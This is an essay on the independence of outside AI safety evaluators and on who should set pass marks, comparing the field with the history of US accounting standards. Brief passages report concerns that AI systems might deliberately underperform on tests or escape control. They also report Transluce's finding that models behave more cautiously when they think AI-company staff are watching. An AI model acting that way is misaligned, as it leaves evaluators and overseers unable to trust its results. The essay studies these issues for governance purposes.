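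Bak-Coleman's objections about future access and donors are harder to meet. An evaluator may soften its report so that the developer invites it back. Under its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing of safeguards only when it decides that a release warrants it and good testing is available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework a score of 25% for replication by third parties, partly because OpenAI never explicitly commits to having an evaluation repeated. Bak-Coleman also says AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Apollo's ban on outside grants has a similar limit, since it covers grants from the organisations that Apollo evaluates but not from a charity whose donors own shares in them.

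### METR as a check on Anthropic

The evaluator METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but thinks it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants.

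Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off and gave Apollo about $1.5 million in start-up money. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

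The last two objections are about size and power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

Anthropic's terms for METR, published a month later, answer part of this criticism by removing the company's veto over METR's reports, but they don't give METR a right to stay. Anthropic also says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse data for its autumn assessment. If METR could not have done that analysis any other way, it depended on Anthropic operationally. METR's team for the assessment amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, which supports Gyges's point about size.

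METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. It found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate, and said in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have written neither. But these findings can't show that METR was as tough as it should have been, because nobody can judge that without knowing what the right verdict was.

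### Which incentive safeguards work without accepted criteria?

A safeguard works without accepted criteria if an outsider can detect a breach without knowing what the verdict should have been. Bans on contingent pay and limits on shareholdings meet this condition because an outsider can check them against contracts and financial records. Recusal also meets it because an outsider can check the list of people who worked on the evaluation.

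Cooling-off periods also meet this condition, since they depend only on dates. GovAI suggests writing them into contracts for embedded evaluators, but to protect developers' secrets. None of the published arrangements appears to include one to protect an evaluator's independence, although a single clause could serve both purposes.

Editorial control is almost as easy to check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but changed none of their conclusions. Anyone with the first and last drafts could confirm this without judging how dangerous the models were.

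An evaluator can disclose friendships and the hope of future access, but readers cannot tell whether these affected the verdict. It is better to reduce such influences where possible. For example, a developer could promise an evaluator a fixed number of assessments and give up the right to cancel them because of a finding. The Forum's letter includes a general request for protection from retaliation, but no developer appears to have made a promise of this kind.

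Paying assessors for accuracy, as in the Gujarat trial, requires agreement on how to measure, but not on where to set the limit. Evaluators who agreed on a test method could therefore use this payment scheme for scores, but not for pass marks.

### Fixing the pass mark before the test

An evaluator who publishes the pass mark before testing cannot choose it to suit the score. The clearest example in AI is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which a model can cross by doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic wrote down this criterion well before METR applied the threshold in November.

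In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR made several estimates of its own, and the choice between them matters a great deal:

| Estimate | Rate of progress (earlier rate = 1) | Below 2? |
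|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's private indicators | 1.97 | Yes, just |
| METR's main estimate from benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 2.8 | No |
| METR's estimate when it included models from all developers | 1.4 | Yes |
| Highest result from METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | No |

Anthropic had fixed the number in advance, but an evaluator also needs to know which estimate to use and how much uncertainty to allow. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so someone has to decide whether the other 20% counts. These open questions probably explain why METR settled on "plausible".

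Researchers writing for Epoch AI, which runs many AI benchmarks, warn that tests of a single ability have the same problem on a smaller scale. An evaluator that fixes a pass mark therefore also has to fix the whole test method, and should say who may make exceptions.

An evaluator that needs to keep its tasks secret can publish the pass mark and a digital fingerprint of the full plan. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the plan, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the plan. After the test, the evaluator could show the plan to a trusted reader.

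OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance, but it treats them as prompts for discussion rather than pass marks. No outside evaluator appears to have published its own numerical pass mark for a leading model before testing it.

### Separating the writers from the testers

If one organisation writes the pass mark and another applies it, the second has no earlier judgement of its own to defend. In its November review, METR applied a pass mark that Anthropic had written, but this separation protects the criteria only if the writer is also independent of the developer. Abdu and Jacobs note in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build AI also play a key role in designing evaluations. The separation can also be less complete than it looks. METR said in 2025 that it was supporting AI companies in developing their safety policies, and an evaluator that had advised on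 a threshold would face a self-review threat when applying it.

Government institutes have divided the work differently. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and there is no record of them running any models. Elsewhere in the exercises, the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. But the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing tasks, as the Kenyan researchers did, from setting the criteria for what counts as harm and how to score it. Setting a pass mark is part of setting criteria, so having different people write and run the tasks does little to protect the pass mark.

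Vague wording can also undo the separation between writers and testers. If the writers say that a model must give "no serious help" to hackers, the testers have to decide what counts as serious help, and so they effectively set the pass mark. They have much less to decide if the writers say that a model fails when it solves 80 or more of 200 listed tasks in one attempt each. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred, so the two organisations would need to agree in advance who decides unexpected cases.

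### Involving the people who rely on the report

Assurance standards encourage auditors to ask the readers of a report whether the criteria suit them. This makes sense for AI too, because readers differ in how much danger they can tolerate. Suppose a health ministry and an insurer will both use an evaluator's report on the 200 hacking tasks. The ministry says before the test that it would not accept a model that solves more than 20%, because its hospitals run old software. The insurer would accept up to 50% and charge a higher premium. If the model solves 42%, the evaluator can report that it fails the ministry's criterion and meets the insurer's, without having to choose one threshold for both.

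This method can fail if the readers know too little to choose a sensible pass mark, or if the evaluator consults the wrong readers. The developer's existing shareholders also rely on the report, and most would prefer a pass. Members of the public may bear most of the risk, but an evaluator can't ask them all to approve a pass mark.

No published evaluation of a leading model appears to record that its readers agreed to a pass mark. Evaluators sometimes take the more modest step of explaining what a test is for. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends stating which risks were tested and which situations the results apply to. A hospital could then see that a test involved a casual user with no hacking tools, and give the result less weight.

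### Stating and justifying the assumptions

A score is evidence of safety only if certain assumptions are true. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers list these assumptions, publish them where it is safe, and justify them to outside experts.

They identify three assumptions for a model that already exists. Suppose a model fails a set of hacking tasks, and its developer concludes that it could not help criminals attack a hospital. The developer is assuming that its staff have thought of every important way the model could help, that nobody could attack the hospital without being able to do the tasks, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. A reader who knows all three assumptions can look for the weakest. For instance, if criminals could get in by tricking a receptionist, the model's failure on technical tasks is little evidence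 that it couldn't help them.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers with enough expertise might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that cause harm on their own, because such a system might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Predictions about future models need seven further assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to catch them before the dangerous ability arrives, and Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify this robustly.

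Barnett and Thiergart propose that development should stop if the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, if the developer supplies no justifications, or if the experts find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts should judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Since Barnett and Thiergart also say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, a regulator who applied the rule literally might have to halt much of the leading developers' work today. People who think the risks are extreme may see that as the right result, while others will say that the rule requires a certainty no new technology could provide. This is again a disagreement about where to set the pass mark, in this case for the developer's arguments rather than its models.

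Listing assumptions is useful even without the halt, and it doesn't require agreement on how strong a justification must be. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for doing this, based on a survey of 28 earlier works. Evaluators using the template would justify their choices and state their limitations and assumptions, along with facts such as who did the work and what access they had. Anthropic's August risk report, which numbers its claims and lists its limitations, is a real example of this approach without the halt. No AI law appears to have adopted the halt.

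### Using several evaluators

If several evaluators examine the same model separately, one of them may notice what the others miss. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three evaluators all miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three evaluators use the same tasks and method, they may make the same mistake, and the chance that all three are wrong could remain close to 20%. Evaluators who share funders, friends and offices may also share assumptions, so hiring a third from the same circle adds less protection than hiring an independent one.

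Having several evaluators can also help when there is no agreed pass mark. If they set different marks and publish their reasons, readers learn that the verdict is disputed, and perhaps why. But a developer could publicise only the most favourable verdict, so the evaluators need the right to publish their disagreements. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, also complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that developers select the outside vendors who assess them.

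Developers have begun to use several evaluators, but rarely for the same question. Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face in October. OpenAI's four embedded assessors each cover a different subject. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the same incident at OpenAI for six days in the summer of 2026, but they worked together, so readers did not get two separate conclusions. METR came closer to publishing a disagreement in its autumn assessment of Anthropic. According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff involved judged that progress had roughly doubled, which shows that the team was not unanimous.

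### Recording changes and leaving out the verdict

Evaluators will have to revise their criteria as they learn more. A public log of changes makes it harder to revise them quietly. Anthropic keeps one for its policy.

A log that records only the old and new wording doesn't show what the evaluator knew when it made the change, which matters most. Suppose an evaluator raises the score at which a model fails from 40% to 50%. If it had already seen a model score 42%, the change turned a known failure into a pass. If it first saw that score afterwards, the change looks innocent. The log should therefore include the date of the change, the reason for it and every relevant score available at the time. The evaluator could also publish the verdict under the old threshold for the first model tested under the new one.

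An evaluator can also report its findings and leave the verdict to someone else, as accountants do in agreed-upon procedures engagements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the current talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgement. The American telecommunications agency NTIA had similarly concluded that auditors may have to weigh many factors when there are no consensus standards, and that readers then particularly need to know the audit's scope and method.

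METR took a similar approach in its companion study of Anthropic. Its central estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as before, and it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers could compare those figures with any threshold. But Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, so readers who disagreed with METR's interpretation couldn't use the full evidence to reach their own. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing secrets. Redaction can therefore prevent readers from making the decision that an omitted verdict leaves to them.

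The table matches the threats with the safeguards. "Partly" means that a safeguard does some good without accepted criteria but cannot finish the job.

| Threat | Safeguard | Does it need accepted criteria? | Use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | No pay that depends on findings | No | Apollo's rules and the Forum's letter |
| Self-interest | No shares in the developer, and recusal for those who have them | No | Apollo's rules; Anthropic also rejects evaluators with shares in the company |
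| Self-interest | Pay for accurate measurements | Partly. It needs an agreed test method. | None found |
| Self-review | Different people write the criteria and apply them | No, but the writer must be independent and precise | METR's review against Anthropic's threshold, though the developer was the writer |
| Self-review | An outsider checks whether an earlier pass mark was right | **Yes** | None found |
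| Advocacy | The evaluator states and justifies its assumptions | Partly. Experts need a standard for "justified". | Anthropic's August report, in a milder form |
| Familiarity | Cooling-off periods | No | None found for protecting independence |
| Familiarity | Several evaluators publish their disagreements | Partly. Readers can see a dispute but not who is right. | Several evaluators, but seldom on one question |
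| Intimidation | Editorial control, with narrow redactions | No | METR's current terms at Anthropic |
| Intimidation | Access and funding that survive a bad finding | No | Requested in the Forum's letter |
| Intimidation by a developer with more expertise | A rule that the evaluator can cite | **Yes** | None found for judging how much danger is acceptable |
| Any threat that could affect the choice of pass mark | Publishing the mark and method before the test | No, but the mark may still be too lenient | Anthropic's threshold, without a full method |
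| Any threat that could affect the choice of pass mark | Logging changes, with the scores already known | No | Anthropic's change log |
| Any threat that could affect the choice of pass mark | Involving the people who rely on the report | No, but they may choose badly | None found for a pass mark |
| Any threat that could affect the verdict | Reporting findings without a verdict | No, but the reader must then supply the criteria | METR's study of progress at Anthropic, with heavy redactions |
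| All five | A second evaluator redoes the work | **Yes** for the verdict. For the score, an agreed method is enough. | None found for a full repeat of an outside evaluation |

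## Who else could write the criteria, and is it too early?

The safeguards that AI evaluators can adopt by themselves do not determine how much danger is acceptable, so a rule for that has to come from somewhere else. Accountants once had the same problem. American companies paid for audits for decades before anyone issued accepted accounting principles.

### How American accounting got its rules

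Accountants in the early twentieth century had few rules to follow, and companies often left their sales out of their accounts. In 1909, according to the SEC Historical Society, one accountant said that lawyers had a Supreme Court, while each member of his own profession was "a law unto himself". Companies bought audits anyway. Zeff, in *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004*, says that by the end of the 1920s the New York Stock Exchange had persuaded most of its listed companies to have their yearly accounts audited, although the contents of those accounts varied greatly between companies.

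After the 1929 crash, Congress made many of these audits compulsory. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to supply accounts certified by an independent accountant. A 1934 law created the SEC and gave it power over listed companies' annual reports, including the power to prescribe accounting methods. The SEC did not use that power to write a full rulebook.

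Auditors therefore relied on custom, textbooks and their own judgement, and above all on consistency. In letters exchanged between 1932 and 1934, the stock exchange and the accountants' professional institute had agreed that a company could choose its own methods within broad limits, but had to disclose them and use the same ones every year. The institute wrote down only a handful of principles. An auditor could object if a company changed how it valued its inventory without telling anyone, but had much less to cite if the company had always used a poor method. In 1937, the SEC's chief accountant, Carman Blough, still found it "difficult to name many principles that are generally accepted", according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Status of GAAP*.

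A year later, the SEC announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if their methods lacked "substantial authoritative support", even if the company disclosed those methods. It did not list the methods that had such support. The SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged* calls the announcement a virtual invitation to accountants to write the principles themselves. Their institute gave the job to its Committee on Accounting Procedure, which it enlarged from 8 members to 22 in 1939. Most were practising auditors. The SEC's chairman promised them help but warned that the agency would step in if they failed, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Committee on Accounting Procedure*. The committee issued its bulletin on pricing stock in 1947, 14 years after the Securities Act.

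Auditors also lacked agreed methods for checking the figures. In 1938, it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, much of it stock in warehouses. The auditors had not watched anyone count the goods, because normal practice did not require it. The profession changed that practice the following year. A better rule for valuing stock would not have exposed this fraud.

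The early rule-writers were part-time volunteers. Zeff (2021), in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*, describes a committee that had few staff and says the SEC often intervened in its deliberations. Critics complained that the committee could not agree on the hardest problems, such as how to account for mergers or changing prices, and in 1959 the institute replaced it with the Accounting Principles Board.

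The new board soon lost an argument over a tax credit. From 1962, a company that bought a machine for $1,000,000 could take up to 7% of the price, or $70,000, off its tax bill. If the machine lasted ten years, the company could count the whole credit as profit in the first year or spread it at $7,000 a year. The first year's profit would differ by:

70,000 − 7,000 = $63,000

The board required companies to spread the credit. Several of the largest audit firms refused to insist on this, and the SEC said it would accept other methods. In 1964 the board dropped the requirement, so an auditor could no longer call either figure wrong.

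FASB replaced the board in 1973. It had seven full-time members, who had to give up their previous jobs, and the SEC recognised its standards as authoritative. By then, audits had been compulsory for American companies for 40 years.

The profession went on writing the standards for how to audit, and audit firms reviewed one another's work. This arrangement ended after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in separate entities. Under the practice of the time, it could do this if outsiders supplied at least 3% of an entity's capital and their money was truly at risk. One of these entities, Chewco, had about $383 million of capital, so it needed about $11.5 million from outsiders. Cash collateral covered about $6.6 million of the outsiders' money, which left:

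(11.5 − 6.6) ÷ 383 ≈ 1.3%

Enron had to restate several years of accounts. The 3% rule had given it a target, but investigators used the same rule to show that the accounts were wrong.

In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It writes standards for audits of public companies, inspects the audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from the work. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules. In 2003, the board adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as a temporary measure, so it too began with rules auditors had written for themselves.

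This history gives AI evaluators some encouragement, because it shows that audits can be useful before standards exist. An auditor in 1930 could confirm that a company's cash was in the bank, just as an evaluator today can confirm that a developer ran the tests it reported. Early audits also gave later rule-writers examples of what companies did. But readers of the accounts could not reliably compare two companies, and the rules came slowly even though the SEC could reject a company's accounts. AI evaluators have no such authority behind them. The phrase "substantial authoritative support" also favoured methods that were already common, so private habits had a good chance of becoming official rules.

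### Boards that would govern the auditors

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls for a permanent body to write standards for AI audits and keep revising them. Accounting, aviation, nuclear power and drug safety all have independent bodies that turn industry practice into public standards. Manheim and colleagues think standards written by AI companies alone lack credibility, and they want developers, auditors, governments and the public to stay involved after the first draft.

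Their board would have auditors examine how a developer builds a model as well as the finished model, since someone could tamper with the training data without leaving visible signs in the model. Auditors could also ask developers to write down predictions before training. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will solve about 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 55%. Even if 55% is below the pass mark, the developer has learned that it understands the model less well than it thought.

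Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but they hope it would also move as quickly as a private organisation. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and specialisms.

They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all the most capable AI systems. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and depend less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The levels describe how much confidence an audit provides,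 so even a level 4 audit would not show whether its pass mark was a good one.

Both boards would mainly govern how auditors work. The PCAOB can punish an auditor who never checks a client's inventory, but the rule for valuing that inventory comes from FASB. An AI version of the PCAOB would need an AI version of FASB, or its inspectors would have to judge auditors who had each chosen their own pass marks.

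### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would write the tests for AI under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

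Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Of all the proposals here, this one comes closest to a legally binding pass mark for AI. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would initially consult the leading developers about them, and later build secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

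In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy specialists object to the funding. One was previously the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and another was the chief AI adviser at NIST, the American standards agency. They compare the arrangement to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings, and note that FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber those from industry. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining "safe" and "tested". A separate group would carry out the evaluations.

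This division would address the problem that S&P faced, because the people setting the standard would not depend on the companies that must meet it. But someone else would have to fund the work, and most experts who understand the most capable models work in private companies. Those who left to help set the standard would not be fully independent if they expected to return to their old employers.

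By September, the companies' own plans had moved away from federal oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against one. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), summarising an account in The Information, reports that the three companies had first wanted a federally supervised body, but now hoped to launch one without government oversight by early 2027, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

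The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would do for AI what FASB and the PCAOB do for accounts, but the companies being audited would control it. FINRA also began as an industry organisation, but brokers must follow its rules, and it needs the SEC's approval to change most of them. If the AI companies copied FINRA's structure without a supervisor, their authority would lack the oversight that makes outsiders trust FINRA.

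### Licensed verifiers, European standards and private certificates

Some American reformers want states to license several private "independent verification organisations". The state would set broad goals, such as preventing a model from helping with mass-casualty attacks. Each organisation would propose its own way of testing whether models meet those goals, and the state could withdraw the licence of one that did badly. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, offered developers some protection against lawsuits if they obtained certification from such a body.

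Competition between verifiers could produce better tests more quickly than a single regulator, but developers could also shop for a lenient verifier, as bond issuers could shop for a lenient rating agency. The state could prevent this by setting the pass mark itself or by assigning verifiers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. Either would remove much of the developer's choice, and therefore much of the competition.

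Interest in verification has spread beyond the states. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California proposed independent monitors for AI companies in November.

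The European Union already has a way to give private standards legal effect. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised standard". If the Commission accepts the result and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Harmonised standards would easily count as established criteria in an auditor's sense. But the process is slow. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by the end of April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice fills the gap until a harmonised standard exists.

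Companies can also now pay to be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI that an international committee published in December 2023. An auditor can check whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and acted on what it found. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. The standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be, so two developers with very different thresholds could both qualify.

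AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a standard for AI agents that includes technical tests, repeated every quarter. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has agreed to offer it alongside SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over areas such as data security. The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents, which gives it a reason to keep the tests strict, since lenient ones would lead to more claims. This incentive works best for frequent, modest losses, such as those from a customer service agent that gives away refunds. Claims would give an insurer much less information about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

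| Proposal | Who writes the criteria | Who approves them | Who pays | How fast they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit standards board | An independent board, with continuing public involvement | The board, if it gets a mandate like those in accounting or aviation | Needs money that industry does not control, to be credible | Continuous revision |
| Overseer of auditors | The overseer, mainly for auditors' conduct | The government | Compulsory fees on companies, if it copies the PCAOB | As fast as a private organisation, its supporters hope |
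| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, under federal oversight | Mostly industry | Perhaps quarterly |
| The labs' Standards Authority | The industry body | No government approval planned | Probably its members | As fast as its members agree |
| Licensed verification organisations | Each organisation, within goals set by the state | The state, through the licence | Usually the developer | Fast, if the licence allows it |
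| European harmonised standards | Committees of experts, many from companies | The European Commission | Mostly the participants and their employers | Years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee | National standards bodies, by vote | Companies that buy certification | Review at least every five years |
| AIUC-1 | A private company | The same company | Companies that buy certification | Quarterly testing |

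### What the White House accord asks for

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page accord describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

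- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said that AI companies should police themselves. A White House official had already told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies had not agreed on anything and so needed to reach a consensus on standards.

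In December, the signatories accepted deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time could therefore start a month before the client has written the standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Auditors also came before standards in the 1930s, but the gap was much longer and the standards were not the companies' own.

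Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a serious gap because it requires independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls and limit it to a narrow task, another could give full access to a qualified assessor with no ties to it, and both would have kept the same promise. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and outside checks on the quality of assessors' work.

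Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Her description of the gap still fits the terms that Mascellino reports. Her remedies address the assessor's competence and independence more than the pass mark. She says assessors should use defined criteria, but criteria defined by the developer would meet that request.

The obvious candidates for the work have critics too. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Outside firms, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, have fewer ties to those companies but less experience of testing for loss of control. They may also want more business from the companies they assess.

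### The case for waiting

People who want to wait fear that a standard written now would lock in weak tests. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shows how short a test's useful life can be. When researchers released it in November 2023, GPT-4 answered about 39% correctly. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's o3 scored about 88%. Europe's standards committees had almost two years for their work. If they had chosen GPQA when it appeared, it would have been nearly useless before their deadline.

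GPQA measures knowledge, and a test of long and dangerous projects might stay useful for longer. But METR found in 2026 that most of Anthropic's tests for automated research had also become too easy to give a conclusive answer. The newer proposals assume that tests will keep becoming too easy, which is why Hassabis wants revisions about every quarter. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

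Tests can also fail without becoming too easy. Manheim and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers, which made outsiders doubt its score even if it had not trained on them. A compulsory public test would be even more exposed to this problem. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a different problem, which Transluce reported in August 2026. Transluce's researchers kept the task the same but changed who the model thought it was talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to employees of AI companies. The effect was small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, so testers may not notice it.

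A fixed standard could also encourage developers to run the listed tests and look no further. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, says that evaluations need compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibility, as well as measurement standards, to avoid becoming "a checkbox exercise". Developers also have most of the money and expertise, so a standard written in a hurry would probably suit them.

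### The case for starting now

People who want to start writing criteria now reply that evaluators will settle the question by default if everyone else waits. An evaluator with a report due next month has to use some pass mark, and the next evaluator will find it convenient to copy that mark. After a few years, a court or regulator that asks what competent evaluators do will find an established practice that no outsider ever debated. The SEC's test of "substantial authoritative support" worked in much this way, and lawmakers in California and New York have already built on frameworks that developers wrote for themselves. METR's marking scheme, Apollo's four claims and the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard could all become normal practice in the same way.

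They also say a standard doesn't have to be static. Manheim and colleagues agree with much of the case for waiting, and say that today's standards probably won't be sufficient in a year. They conclude that AI needs a body that can keep revising standards. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. The specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations say there is no settled science of assessment, but treat this as something to design for rather than a reason to delay.

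Those who prefer to wait can answer that temporary numbers, such as the 3% rule that Enron used, tend to become permanent. That rule began as a minimum for certain leasing deals, and the SEC's staff warned that some deals would need more. Accountants then applied it to all kinds of entities, and companies treated the minimum as enough. An evaluator's private pass mark is easy to abandon because no law depends on it. If several evaluators use different marks, the field may also learn which ones give useful warnings.

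That last benefit depends on evaluators publishing their marks and testing similar models, which they seldom do. It also takes time that the field may not have. Decades of disagreement were tolerable in accounting because bad accounts usually ruined one company at a time, and other companies' auditors could learn from each failure.

The two sides disagree less if the limit on danger is kept separate from the test. In the experiment with biology graduates, a model raised the success rate from 10% to 25%. A standard could fail any model that raises such people's success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and this one would fail. The laboratory tasks would need regular replacement, but the limit of 10 points would still make sense for next year's model. Waiting for better science could make the measurement more accurate, but it would not settle whether 10 points is too many, because that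 depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the model's benefits.

Some dangers are harder to treat this way. The chance that a developer will lose control of its models can't yet be measured well enough to compare with a limit, so a numerical limit set now would be mostly meaningless. For these dangers, a standard could instead cover the evaluator's access, the record of assumptions and when the conclusion expires.

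Separating the limit from the test would also ease a conflict between speed and fairness. The IASB normally gives the public at least 120 days to comment on a draft standard. A body that rewrote everything each quarter would have about 90 days for drafting, consultation and approval together. It could instead consult at length on the limit and replace the tests quickly, publishing a reason for each change. It would need to be careful, because a harder or easier test can change what the limit allows in practice, even if its wording stays the same.

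In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out plans to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The SEC did something similar in 1938, when it let accountants draft accounting principles. But the SEC could refuse a company's accounts if they fell short, whereas AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.
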